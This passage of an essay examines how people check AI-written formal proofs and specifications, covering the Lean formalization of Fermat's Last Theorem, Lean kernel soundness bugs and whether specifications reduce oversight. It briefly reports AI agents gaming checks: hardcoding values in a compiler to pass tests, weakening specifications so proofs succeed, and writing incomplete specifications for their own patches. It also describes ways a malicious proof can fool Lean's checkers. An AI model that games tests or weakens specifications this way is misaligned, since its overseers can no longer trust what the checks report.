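Mei and Douglas test for contradictory hypotheses by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the same proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. The test detects the contradiction in the Fresnel theorem's hypotheses, but Mei and Douglas developed it after a review of that proof had already found the contradiction, so the example is weak evidence that the test will catch others. The test also requires a finished proof, and it can miss contradictory hypotheses if the proof never uses the contradiction.

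Another check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. It caught a false claim that a model had translated faithfully into Lean. The claim was that for any suitable function f, a single constant C limits the size of a certain error for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the error is |z| and the claimed limit is C|z|². C would therefore have to be at least 1/|z|, which is 1,000 at z = 0.001 and grows without bound as z approaches 0, so no constant works.

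Every method that relied on a model's judgment accepted this statement, which is reasonable if the only task is to compare it with the source. A false theorem like this one at least can't be proved. The misstated versions of problems 75 and 124 were true and provable, so proving them did not reveal the errors.

Combining the checks reduces errors but creates more false alarms. The table shows results for 471 statements about mathematical functions, 289 of them incorrect, including some that the researchers deliberately altered.

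| | Incorrect statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All checks combined | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 82 of 182 (45.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 comparing the statements directly | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 32 of 182 (17.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 comparing the statements directly | 72 of 232 (31.0%) | 22 of 182 (12.1%) |

The combined checks let through 23 fewer incorrect statements than GPT-5.5 alone, but also flagged 50 more correct ones. AI agents handle the simpler flags, such as a mismatch in conventions, and pass the difficult ones to a human expert. Mei and Douglas say this significantly reduces the expert's work, but they don't report how much time the remaining cases take.

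The project has stated 1,326 of the reference work's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean. Of these, 1,142 have complete proofs, but only 641 have passed the checks on their statements. So at least 501 have a complete proof of a statement that nobody has yet confirmed is the right one.

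## The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the statement people had to check

A misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem would be relatively easy to notice, because many people know the subject and the definitions are short. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem that Lean could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting results. People wrote the one-line goal and no other mathematics or Lean, though they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement.

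The alternative is to have experts read the argument. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Anthropic's announcement recounts that two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor, and the version published in 1995 was 129 pages long. People don't have to read the Lean proof to know that it has no such gap. They only have to decide whether the one-line goal is Fermat's theorem, which requires far less judgment, so they are less likely to be wrong.

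### Why a bad intermediate statement can't spoil the theorem

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements. To prove a statement, an agent may use the statements below it in the graph, which need proofs of their own. The agents wrote nearly all of these statements themselves, along with the definitions in them.

If an intermediate statement is false, it has no valid proof, and everything that depends on it stays unproved. If it is true but badly chosen, an agent may be able to prove it, but it won't help prove the statement it was meant to support.

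Badly chosen definitions are harmless for a less obvious reason. In outline, the proof assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses it to build another equation, called a Frey curve. One part of the proof shows that this curve must have a technical property called modularity, and another shows that it can't. If the agents had defined "modular" so loosely that every curve qualified, the first part would be trivial, but the second would require proving that no Frey curve exists, which is as hard as proving Fermat's theorem. If they had defined it so strictly that no curve qualified, the second part would be trivial, but the first would be just as hard. As long as both parts are proved using the same definition, the theorem follows, whatever "modular" means.

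The agents' definitions differed from the usual ones. Claude's own assessment of the project describes modularity as a property of one chosen equation for a curve, and several famous theorems appear only in the special cases the argument needs. None of this weakens the final result, because the statement being proved involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

Agents still checked most statements before working on them, because trying to prove a false one wastes time. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at about 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54 p.m. On the eleventh day, a false lemma passed one agent's review. Before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

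Another mistake came to light about 90 minutes before the end. An agent had approved a lemma after canceling a multiplication that can't be canceled. On a 12-hour clock, for example, you can't cancel a doubling, because 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock both double to 2 o'clock. The agents' reviews were fallible, but their mistakes could only add to the project's work, which came to about six billion tokens of output.

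### What a reader has to read or trust

| Part | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|
| The goal | Read one line |
| Mathlib's definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers | Read them, or trust the many people who use them |
| Lean's three standard axioms | Accept them, as Mathlib does |
| The tool that compares the theorem with the goal | Trust it, along with the computer it runs on |
| Lean's proof checker and a second, independent one | Trust that at least one of them is right |

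Mathlib is Lean's main community library of mathematics. The axioms are general principles of reasoning, such as the principle that two statements are equal if each implies the other.

The goal is short, but an error in it could still matter. If it allowed zero, it would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the agents could never have proved it. If it covered only values of n greater than 3, it would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof that left out cubes. No check on the proof would reveal the omission, but almost any mathematician who read the line would notice it.

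The "Proved" mark on Prove2Me is weaker evidence than it looks, because the platform checks each proof separately and assumes the statements it relies on. If two statements relied on each other, both proofs could pass without establishing either statement. On the night the last proof passed, someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was formalized. A Claude agent answered that the honest description for the moment was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

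The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. That build fails if the final theorem depends on an unfinished proof or on any axiom beyond the standard three. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

### Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement

Anthropic then ran comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted file stating what it must prove. Lean's *Comparator* explains that the tool first builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer, and exports them as data. It compares the definitions as well as the theorem, because a submission could repeat the goal word for word but change what "+" means. For Fermat's theorem, the trusted file imports only Mathlib, so none of the agents' own definitions could affect the goal.

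Comparator's guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the submission on the same machine, because the submission's code could have altered the trusted file. Anthropic has published the proof, so skeptics can check it on a clean machine. They need a powerful one, because a full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory.

Comparator can't judge an answer that the solver must supply. Lean's example is a challenge to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must fill in a blank with a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Lean therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for any challenge with such a blank, but the Fermat goal has no blank to fill.

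A second checker protects against errors in the first. Nanoda is an independent version of Lean's kernel, written in a different programming language, Rust. It accepted every part of the Fermat proof, after small published changes to make nanoda faster. An invalid proof could pass both checkers only if each had a fault that let it through. But nanoda checks the same statement as Lean's kernel, so it can't detect a wrong statement.

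### The Riemann hypothesis

People had been confident of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s, so a fault in Lean would not have led them to believe something false. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization.

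The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because no earlier proof existed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no traditional written proof, which Alpöge said would be too long for anyone to check. The next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

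The statement is still short. It is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. But the zeta function is harder to define than addition. The series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … has a finite sum only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there, so a reader also has to check how the definition extends the function to other values of s. Mathlib contains such a definition, which people wrote before this proof existed, so a reader doesn't have to judge the statement from scratch.

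### Faults in Lean and the checks that resist them

When nobody can read a proof, its reliability depends on the software that checks it. In 2026 researchers found several ways to make parts of Lean accept false theorems.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside the kernel. For certain inputs, the compiled version of a text function gave a different result from its mathematical definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the security company could "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed the check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. Listing the proof's axioms exposed the trick by showing a fourth axiom that relies on compiled code.

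Two faults in the kernel were more serious. Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered the first, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). It did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the second fault did affect comparator. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, revealed this fault. In a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report.

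Brossard notes that the false disproof also passed nanoda, and concludes that a second checker was not enough. The kernel and nanoda had different bugs, though, and a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers had only just fixed theirs. A second checker therefore makes cheating harder but not impossible, and only if people keep it up to date.

| Fault | A check that it does not defeat |
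|---|---|
| Compiled code that disagrees with its definition | Listing the axioms |
| Kernel fault fixed on July 22 | Comparator with Lean's kernel |
| Kernel fault fixed on July 28 | Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well |

A wider search followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five definite soundness faults, including those from July. Two of the five could affect people who used comparator without a second checker.

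The official advice has changed too. An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference had comparator run proofs through Lean's kernel alone, and gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples of high risk. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to those examples and instructs users to run several independently written kernels whenever a proof might be malicious. Lean now comes with five checkers, including two verified kernels.

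The kernel faults matter mainly when someone deliberately exploits them, and an honest proof is unlikely to trigger them by accident. But Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more cases because AI systems are very good at finding such faults. Fixing the faults can also mean changing existing proofs. According to Claude's assessment, moving the Fermat project from Lean 4.30, which had the July 28 fault, to version 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. The line stating the goal, which people had to read, stayed the same.

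### Theorems that are hard to state

Some theorems have statements that only experts can judge. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports on a proof by an OpenAI model of the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks mathematicians to put a theory from particle physics on a rigorous footing. Lean checked every step of the formal proof, which has about one million lines, a small fraction of the length of the Fermat proof. But five outside physicists still had to decide whether the Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI announced the result on October 26, 2026, and on November 10 the physicists said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

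The meaning of a one-line theorem can depend on thousands of definitions. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians combined more than 3,000 definitions to define a perfectoid space, an object from modern geometry, in Lean. Any theorem about perfectoid spaces would depend on all of them. Readers can rely on definitions that many people already use, so they have the most to check when the definitions are new.

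The classification of finite simple groups needs many new definitions. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Scientific American (2015) calls the theorem quite simple and its proof gigantic, at some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. In ordinary language, the theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

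*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in only a few lines of Lean, but someone first has to define the families and all 26 sporadic groups. An error in these definitions changes the theorem, unlike an error in the Fermat agents' definition of modularity. If the definition of a sporadic group describes the wrong group, the real one may be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and people would discover the mistake when they failed to prove it. If the definition of a family is too broad, the theorem becomes easier to prove and Lean does not flag the error. A family that included every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial.

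Lean users saw early on that people would have to vouch for the statement. Thales (2019) suggested writing it without a proof and having people stake their reputations on its correctness. In a later discussion that included Carneiro (2024), Johan Commelin argued that people should write the statement by hand even if AI supplied the proof. Another participant thought that defining the sporadic groups would be easy but proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. That is a problem for reviewers, because proving known facts about a definition is one of the best ways to test it.

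Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification on October 26, 2026. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In one case, Axiom Math found counterexamples to an assertion in a published proof of a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. This did not threaten the classification, because other proofs of that step remain valid, and the company also developed a new one. Lean is very good at exposing false steps like this, even when human referees have missed them, but it does not protect against a definition that is too broad.

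### Libraries in which every statement matters

How much people have to read also depends on what they want from a proof. Someone who only wants to know that Fermat's theorem is true can ignore the other 29,510 theorems, but anyone who wants to reuse one of them has to read it carefully. According to the project's documentation, none of the project's versions of the famous theorems it relies on should be cited as the general result.

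The Fermat proof can be good evidence for the theorem and still be unsuitable for Mathlib, whose maintainers want general theorems that people can read and reuse. The proof would fail most of the library's mechanical entry rules, and more than 900 of its files exceed the 1,500-line limit. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody could honestly claim to understand all 13 million lines of this proof.

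Axiom's other large project was a library from the start. The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebra and geometry, begun in 2005 by Johan de Jong of Columbia University. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is more code than the Fermat proof, but the library has no single statement that a reader can check instead of the rest. Axiom wants mathematicians and AI agents to build on the library, so somebody may need any of its definitions or theorems.

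The links between theorems provide some protection, because a wrong definition can make a known theorem impossible to prove. But a definition that is too narrow may break few proofs. Suppose a library defined "group" to include only groups in which the order of operations makes no difference. Every theorem about all groups would still be true and have a proof, but none would apply to the rotations of a cube, where order matters. Only a result that needed one of the excluded groups would expose the mistake.

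Mehta's account includes little about how people reviewed the statements, and describes no review of individual ones. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, says that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught the agents a human sense of taste, and that the agents later developed it on their own, but this concerns how to write good Lean. Axiom's summary of its work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem covers the mathematics and the formal proof, but not who reviewed the definitions.

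Reviewing them all would be a large job, since even one statement per page would come to more than 7,600 statements for the Stacks Project. In Google DeepMind's audit of formal conjectures, at least 14 of 100 statements did not match their sources. At that rate, more than 1,000 of the 7,600 would be wrong. The true rate could be much lower, since a reference work defines its terms more carefully than many papers that pose conjectures. To find out, people would have to compare at least a sample of the Lean statements with the original text.

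Other projects face the same task. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used AI agents to turn 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions and theorems. Reading them all once, at five minutes each, would take a person about 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

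## Arguments that evidence reduces oversight and that it only moves it

Reading 45,000 formal statements is a large job, but also reading their proofs would be a far larger one. People who expect evidence to reduce oversight emphasize the reading it makes unnecessary, while their critics emphasize the reading that remains. Some of the critics' objections are almost 50 years old.

### Why people might stop reading the code

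Kleppmann expects people to stop reading AI-written code, just as programmers don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. He argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI agents write the proofs, he says, most of the cost of proof disappears, and it doesn't matter if they sometimes write nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again. He also imagines AI translating specifications to and from ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing some subtleties manageable.

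The comparison with compilers works only up to a point. Programmers can ignore machine code because their source code already determines nearly everything they care about. A specification usually determines much less. Lahiri's two conditions for removing duplicates, for example, allow infinitely many results for a single list. A specification as definite as source code might have to be about as long. People also trust compilers because huge numbers of programs have passed through them, and a fault that one user reports gets fixed for everyone. A proof checker can build up a similar record, but a specification written for one new program has no such record.

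De Moura argues that a specification defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. An agent can tailor its code to a test suite. According to de Moura, a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote contains fixed values that serve only to pass the tests. That trick does not work with a proof, which covers every input. Proofs can also expose faults that tests and reviewers tend to miss. In de Moura's example, encryption code gives all the right outputs, but its running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker who timed it could learn something about the key. A proof exposes the leak if the specification requires the running time to be independent of the key.

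De Moura's best idea for making specifications easier to write is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one. Suppose an owner wants software that finds the nearest shop. The simple program measures the distance to every shop and picks the closest, while the fast one uses a complicated index of the map. The owner reads only the simple program, and the agent proves that the two always give the same answer. The owner can also try the simple program on a few familiar streets. The same specification will work for any faster version written later.

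But de Moura writes that the engineer's role changes without shrinking, because engineers will spend more time on specifications and design. In the terms used above, he predicts that oversight will move and that its results will improve. Kleppmann's prediction that people will skip reviewing the code is closer to a claim that oversight will shrink.

### Why the specification may be the harder part

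Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that to prove an AI-written system is entirely correct, someone must first write a flawless and comprehensive specification. For a messy real-world application, that specification is often longer and harder to write than the program, a problem Livshits calls a "specification inversion". Programmers who write code by hand work out what it should do as they go. Livshits therefore expects a line of specification to take more thought than a line of code.

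Only a claim of total correctness needs a flawless specification. Dubray's "no lost charge" property was far from a full description of the payment software, yet checking it exposed real faults. Partial properties are easy to get wrong, though, as Livshits's essay unintentionally shows. It recommends property-based testing, in which a tool checks a general rule on thousands of random inputs. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that the result is in ascending order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

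How long a specification has to be depends on the kind of software. Animats, a programmer who used to write formal specifications, comments in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, that only some problems have a specification simpler than the code. A file system is one example, because its specification can treat files as huge arrays of bytes and ignore how the disk stores them. Specifications get harder to write as a program offers its users more functions. Commenters in the same discussion agree that it is easier to specify that something must never happen.

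### The objections of 1979 and 1988

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already objected that real specifications are often about as large as the systems they describe. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. They added that such specifications change daily or even hourly, while the specification of a standard algorithm can stay the same for decades.

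Their main argument was that mathematicians trust a theorem after others have read it, restated it, generalized it and used it. A 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program could never gain trust in this way, because nobody would willingly read it. They also predicted that a verifier would never report success on a real program.

That prediction was wrong. *Limits of Correctness in Computers* (Smith, 1985) still put the limit of program proofs at several hundred lines, but seL4 later exceeded it many times over, and people now accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that none of them has read. A proof checker can replace the readers who used to check each step, but not the people who read and use the definitions. Lean's definition of a whole number deserves trust largely because so many mathematicians rely on it, the kind of social process De Millo and colleagues described.

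Another of their objections has lasted better, which is that the requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so someone has to make an informal step from one to the other. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) agrees that this translation is still unverified and loses information, although newer specification languages such as Quint let people explore edge cases as they write. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about theoretical computer science, considers the problem worse for programs than for mathematics, where what to prove is usually clear. The Erdős problems show that what to prove isn't always clear in mathematics either.

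De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards. They cited the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none. If an owner drops other checks because of a proof, the owner could accept more faults than before.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic idea of verification that only its most naive supporters held. At least one reader, Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, seems to have accepted that choice. He thanked the journal for an article that explained why he should not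 look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. As Barwise (1989) explains the argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, people can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and people can know how it will behave only from experience, which is never certain. A proof therefore can't guarantee what the machine will do.

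In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a claim that nobody in their field had made. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had made it. Barwise quotes a passage in which Hoare claims that pure deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. But Barwise doesn't think Fetzer's argument dooms verification. A proof applies only to a mathematical model of the computer, but a gap between model and reality exists wherever people apply mathematics, and models of computers are better than most.

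In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes one step, so verification is certainly possible. This settles the point about possibility, but the specification is vacuous, so an owner learns nothing about the program from the proof.

Fetzer's objection concerns faults in the trusted base, such as the memory fault in Lean's runtime, and not the owner's intent. The remedy is testing, which even verified systems need. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what was left to test. Klein's list included the parts that the proof assumes, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up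 testing altogether. Fetzer later came close to this position. In a 1990 post, he accepted formal assessment alone for video games but not for radiation therapy, where mistakes are serious.

### A model of what reading costs

The arguments about length and reuse are easier to compare in a simple model. Suppose an owner expects n implementations of the same specification, such as successive versions of a program. The owner can read every implementation, or read the specification once and rely on proofs that each implementation satisfies it. Let

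- C be the hours needed to read one implementation
- S be the hours needed to read the specification
- R be the hours needed, for each implementation, to check what the specification leaves out, such as speed or unverified libraries

Reading all the code takes nC hours, and relying on the specification takes S + nR hours. The specification saves time if S + nR < nC, which means n must be greater than S/(C − R). If R is as large as C, the specification never saves time, however often the owner reuses it.

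The owner's error rate matters too. In the table, the miss rate is the chance that the owner accepts an implementation that does something unwanted. All the inputs are invented.

| | File system | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Implementations (n) | 10 | 1 |
| Hours to read one implementation (C) | 40 | 20 |
| Hours to read the specification (S) | 8 | 18 |
| Hours per implementation for the rest (R) | 2 | 6 |
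| Total hours, reading the code | 400 | 20 |
| Total hours, relying on the specification | 28 | 24 |
| Miss rate, reading the code | 6% | 6% |
| Miss rate, relying on the specification | 3% | 8% |

Oversight of the file system shrinks, because the owner reads for 28 hours instead of 400 and makes half as many errors. Even a single implementation would take 10 hours of reading instead of 40. The payroll specification is nearly as long as the program, and its reader is less used to formal notation, so the owner spends four more hours and makes more errors. If the pay rules lasted for two implementations, the specification would save time (30 hours instead of 40), but the miss rate would still be higher, so the owner would be providing less oversight even though the work still needed as much.

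Reusing a specification spreads the effort of reading it over many implementations, but doesn't make a misreading any less likely. An owner who reads ten file systems separately, with a 6% chance of accepting a bad one each time, has about a 46% chance of accepting at least one. If the owner instead reads one specification for all ten, and all errors come from misreading it, there is a 97% chance that all ten are fine and a 3% chance that all ten have the same fault.

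Over the life of a program, n is roughly the number of times the code changes for each change to the specification. It is high for software that engineers keep rewriting for speed and about 1 for a typical bug fix, which needs its own statement of what was wrong. Reuse doesn't matter if the specification is short enough. The Fermat project used its goal for only one proof, but the goal was one line long and the proof was 13 million lines long.

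A prohibition such as "no lost charge" has a small S, but R is close to C because the owner still has to review everything else the program does. The prohibition therefore mainly reduces errors rather than reading time.

The miss rates are the hardest numbers to replace with real ones. Jones (2019), in another post titled *Fetzer*, calls it marketing to claim that specifications are shorter than programs and contain fewer errors. For any particular program, it is easy to check whether the specification is shorter, but not whether it contains fewer errors. Silva and colleagues showed that people sometimes mistake weak specifications for strong ones, but did not show whether the same people would have done better by reading the code. METR's maintainers and other human reviewers also disagree too much for code reading to be a fixed standard.

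### Who writes the specification

The model includes only reading time. An owner who also has to write the specification may lose much of the time a short one saves, so the owner is tempted to let the implementing agent write it.

Suppose an owner asks for a function that moves money from one account to another. The agent proves that the total in the two accounts never changes. This is a sensible property, but a function that does nothing also satisfies it, and so does one that moves the money in the wrong direction. An agent can prove too weak a property without trying to deceive anyone. If a proof fails, it can repair the program or relax the requirement, and relaxing the requirement is often easier.

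De Moura counts such revisions as a benefit, because a failed proof can lead to a sharper specification. De Millo and colleagues saw them as a problem. They argued that a proof has value only if the program and the specification are independent, and that the two stop being independent once people revise either one in light of the other.

Both can be right about different revisions. In the money example, the proof might fail because the bank charges a fee, so the total should change and the specification was wrong. Or it might fail because the function loses a cent in rounding, and relaxing the specification would hide the bug. The verifier accepts either revision, so an owner who approved the original specification needs to see every later change to it.

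The condition that De Millo and colleagues set is too strict, though. If the owner reads a specification and correctly judges that it describes what they want, a proof against it is valuable no matter who wrote the specification. Independence matters most when nobody reads the specification that carefully, because then its agreement with the program is the main evidence that either is right. Jones describes verification this way, as writing two programs, calling one the specification and checking that they agree. The specification then counts as correct only because of its name.

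Having separate agents write the program and the specification can catch more errors, but it also gives the owner more questions to answer, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of requests. If it writes both the program and the specification from the same reading, the proof succeeds and the misreading goes unnoticed in 10% of cases. If two agents with independent errors write them separately, both misread the request in only 1% of cases. In another 18%, exactly one of them misreads it, and the proof fails if the specification is strong enough to rule out the other reading. The owner then has to decide which agent was right.

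The benefit depends on the tests and the code having independent authors. A commenter on Hacker News argues that it matters little whether the tests or the code come first, as long as neither author works from the other's output. An AI that writes both will make them match, whichever comes first. Two copies of the same model may misread the same requests, so in the worst case separate authors would do no better than one. In SWE-Proof, Opus 4.8 wrote incomplete specifications for its own patches, which shows the risk of using a single author.

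### AI reviewers and checks on checks

An AI reviewer could read the specification in the owner's place, but it could also misread the request. A second reviewer could check the first, and a third the second, without any of them knowing for certain what the owner wants. De Millo and colleagues open their paper with an older form of this problem. The logician J. Barkley Rosser asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness was the same as his own vague, intuitive idea of it. A proof can't show this, because the intuitive idea isn't formal.

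This regress rules out certainty, but an imperfect check can still reduce errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 specifications are faulty. A person who reads them all misses 30% of the faults. An AI reviewer misses 40% and wrongly flags 10% of the good specifications. For each real fault it finds, it gives an example so clear that the person always recognizes the fault.

| Who reviews | Specifications the person reads | Faulty ones accepted |
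|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 6 |
| AI first, then the person reads only what it flags | 20 | 8 |
| Both review all of them, with independent errors | 100 | 2.4 on average |
| Both review all of them, and the AI overlooks everything the person overlooks | 100 | 6 |

Adding the AI reviewer to a full human review reduces errors if the two overlook different faults. Using it to decide what the person reads saves 80% of the reading but lets two more faults through. This second arrangement would save reading without adding errors only if the AI reviewer overlooked no more faults than the person does. The last row shows why shared misreadings matter, as the AI reviewer finds 12 faults but the person would have found all of them anyway.

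Mathematicians relied on imperfect independent checks long before they had proof checkers. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to consider the matter further. The third proof gave people a good reason to prefer the American result, even though nobody had found the error.

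Software developers can use disagreement in the same way. According to Lean, comparing two independently written proof checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. When the checkers disagree, developers can consult the rules of the logic to find which is wrong. Two AI reviewers who disagree about a specification have no such rules. They can run the program on an example where their readings call for different results, but the owner has to say which result is right.

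Sometimes the owner doesn't yet know what the software should do. De Moura points out that the specification of a voting system or a medical device reflects values as well as logic, so someone has to decide what "correct" means. An AI reviewer might notice that a specification for counting votes doesn't cover ballots marked for two candidates. It could list the options and how each would have changed past results, but the choice belongs to whoever has authority over the election.
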